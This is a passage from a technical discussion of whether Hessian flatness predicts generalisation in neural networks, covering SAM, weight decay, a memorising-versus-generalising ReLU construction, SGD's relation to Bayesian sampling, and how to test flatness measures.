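The networks that generalised were on average about 80 times sharper than those trained with SAM alone, so a low top eigenvalue is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation in this task.

Confidence may explain part of the difference. With cross-entropy loss, curvature shrinks as predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. For two classes, the relevant factor p(1 − p) is 0.0066 when the scores differ by 5 and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing after the network has fitted every example. This makes the network more confident and its minimum flatter without changing any predicted class. Harwani criticises relative flatness for being sensitive to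 confidence, but the largest eigenvalue is also sensitive to it.

SAM did help when combined with weight decay, cutting the number of passes through the data before generalisation by up to a factor of four. Each SAM step computes a second gradient, so computation fell by at most about a factor of two.

Harwani also constructs two ReLU networks with the same Hessian trace. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one neuron for each training example and outputs zero on all other inputs. The generalising network has four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs. For d = 10 and a training set of 100 examples, with the construction's scale set to 1, the networks compare as follows:

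| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Output on new inputs | Always 0 | Correct |
| Trace of the Hessian | 12 | 12 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.12 | At least 1 |
| Number of nonzero eigenvalues | 100 | At most 36 |
| Squared length of the weights | 9,200 | 16 |

Harwani uses the trace and the weight length to argue that weight decay, not flatness, selects the generalising network. The other two rows, which follow from the same construction, show that the generalising network is sharper by its largest eigenvalue but has far fewer sharp directions. Each of its four neurons is used for many examples, so the examples impose overlapping constraints on the weights, whereas each example in the memorising network imposes a separate constraint. Counting null directions therefore separates the two networks correctly, while the usual sharpness measures fail or rank them in the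 wrong order.

The larger eigenvalue also leaves a gap in Harwani's explanation that SAM speeds up generalisation by making sharp memorising solutions unstable. At equal scale, the generalising network in this example would become unstable first.

Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose measuring flatness by a soft rank of the Hessian, which is closer to a count of curved directions than the trace or largest eigenvalue is. They show that it gives the expected gap between training and test loss when there are many examples, provided that the network's confidence matches its accuracy and that its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs. It also gave reliable estimates for less well calibrated networks, as long as they were not overconfident, as networks that have memorised their training data often are.

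### Does gradient descent sample like a Bayesian learner?

The prediction λ/n concerns Bayesian learning, so it applies to trained networks only if SGD finds similar solutions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) explains that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling if its noise is equally strong in all directions and the loss has no degenerate directions, but neither condition holds for neural networks.

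Two small models illustrate the effect of the noise. Both have the form f(x) = P(w)·x, with P = w₁²w₂ in one and P = w₁⁴w₂² in the other. The labels are pure noise, so the best value of P is zero. In both models the solutions are the two axes, and the axis w₁ = 0 is more degenerate, with half the λ of the other. A Bayesian learner with enough data concentrates on that axis.

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies gradient descent with noise that is equal in all directions. A process that starts on the axis w₂ = 0 drifts towards w₁ = 0 because random steps off the axis meet less resistance there. For both models, the calculated pull is proportional to 2/w₁, so it grows without limit near the more degenerate axis. Larsson derives a general version of this bias for analytic losses but leaves open whether the process converges to the limit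 he describes.

The noise in SGD comes from differences between examples. Where P = 0, the gradient on one example is the label noise times x times ∇P. In the first model, ∇P at the point (1, 0) is (0, 1), so noise pushes w₂ away from zero and the slope of the loss then moves w₁ towards zero. In the second, ∇P is zero everywhere on the axis, so SGD stays where it is.

In simulations of models with one or two weights, *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* found that SGD reached the most degenerate point when it could move off the line of solutions along a direction with curvature. Without such a direction, the runs remained spread along the line, while the Bayesian posterior concentrated at the line's most degenerate point. The post shows that in models of this kind, SGD's noise near a critical point is proportional to the Hessian, so it vanishes along null directions. It is unclear whether this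 holds as neatly in large networks.

SGD may move in the right direction but too slowly to get there before training ends. In the first model, with a learning rate of 0.01, single-example batches and label noise of variance 1, w₁ takes about 15,000 steps to fall from 1 to 0.5, and roughly another 105,000 to reach 0.2. The pull weakens as w₁ shrinks, whereas Larsson's grows.

SGD keeps moving along some flat directions, though. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for a broad class of continuous symmetries, gradient noise moves the weights along the flat direction to one fixed point, wherever they start. In the two-weight network with noisy labels, a step with learning rate η multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − η²c², where c is the example's residual times its input. The weights therefore drift towards equal size,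 which gives the flattest solution on the curve.

A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior does not share SGD's preference for the flattest point on the curve, because the strip around the curve has the same area for each doubling of w₁. SGD's preference does not affect generalisation, since every point on the curve gives the same function. SGD also does not always favour flatness. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) solves a model exactly and finds that SGD selects a single sharpness from a wide range of equally good solutions, moving to a flatter or a sharper one depending on the setting.

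*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that running noiseless training forever can lead to a different result from letting a noisy process settle and then reducing its noise to zero. In the two-weight network, noiseless training stays at the first solution it reaches, while any persistent noise eventually erases the effect of the starting point.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which degenerate regions slow the movement and some places are hard to reach. Under reasonable settings, the distribution that SGD settles into locally is a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which weights are accessible. A later version of the paper adds that this settled distribution may not exist. The theory therefore does not imply that λ/n predicts how well a given network generalises, and this remains a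 hypothesis to test.

### Using a measured flatness

Measured flatness supports conclusions about the weights, such as how coarsely they can be rounded before outputs on the probe data change. It is not enough on its own to draw a conclusion about test error, because a value from a single network has no natural reference point and may depend on how the weights are scaled or how confident the network's predictions are.

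A comparison is more informative if the networks share an architecture, training set and final training loss, and if one measures their flatness on the same examples. One can first check that the measure stays the same after rescaling some neurons, inserting a matrix in an attention head and shifting the class scores. A useful measure should also rank networks trained with added wrong labels as more complex. One can then vary a single setting, train several networks at each value, and compute the measure's correlation with generalisation within each group. The measure is useful only if it improves predictions that already use the learning rate, weight norm, confidence and loss on held-out data.

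The expected effect may also be too small to detect. Suppose two networks, each trained on 50,000 examples, have equal loss and estimated learning coefficients of 120 and 100. If the λ/n formula applies, their expected errors differ by 20/50,000 = 0.0004. If the per-example difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average difference over 10,000 test examples has a standard error of 0.002, five times the predicted effect.

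Researchers can measure generalisation directly when they have held-out data, so a flatness measure would be most valuable for inputs unlike any available data. The correlational evidence is discouraging there too. In several of Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, the sharper networks had lower error on such inputs.
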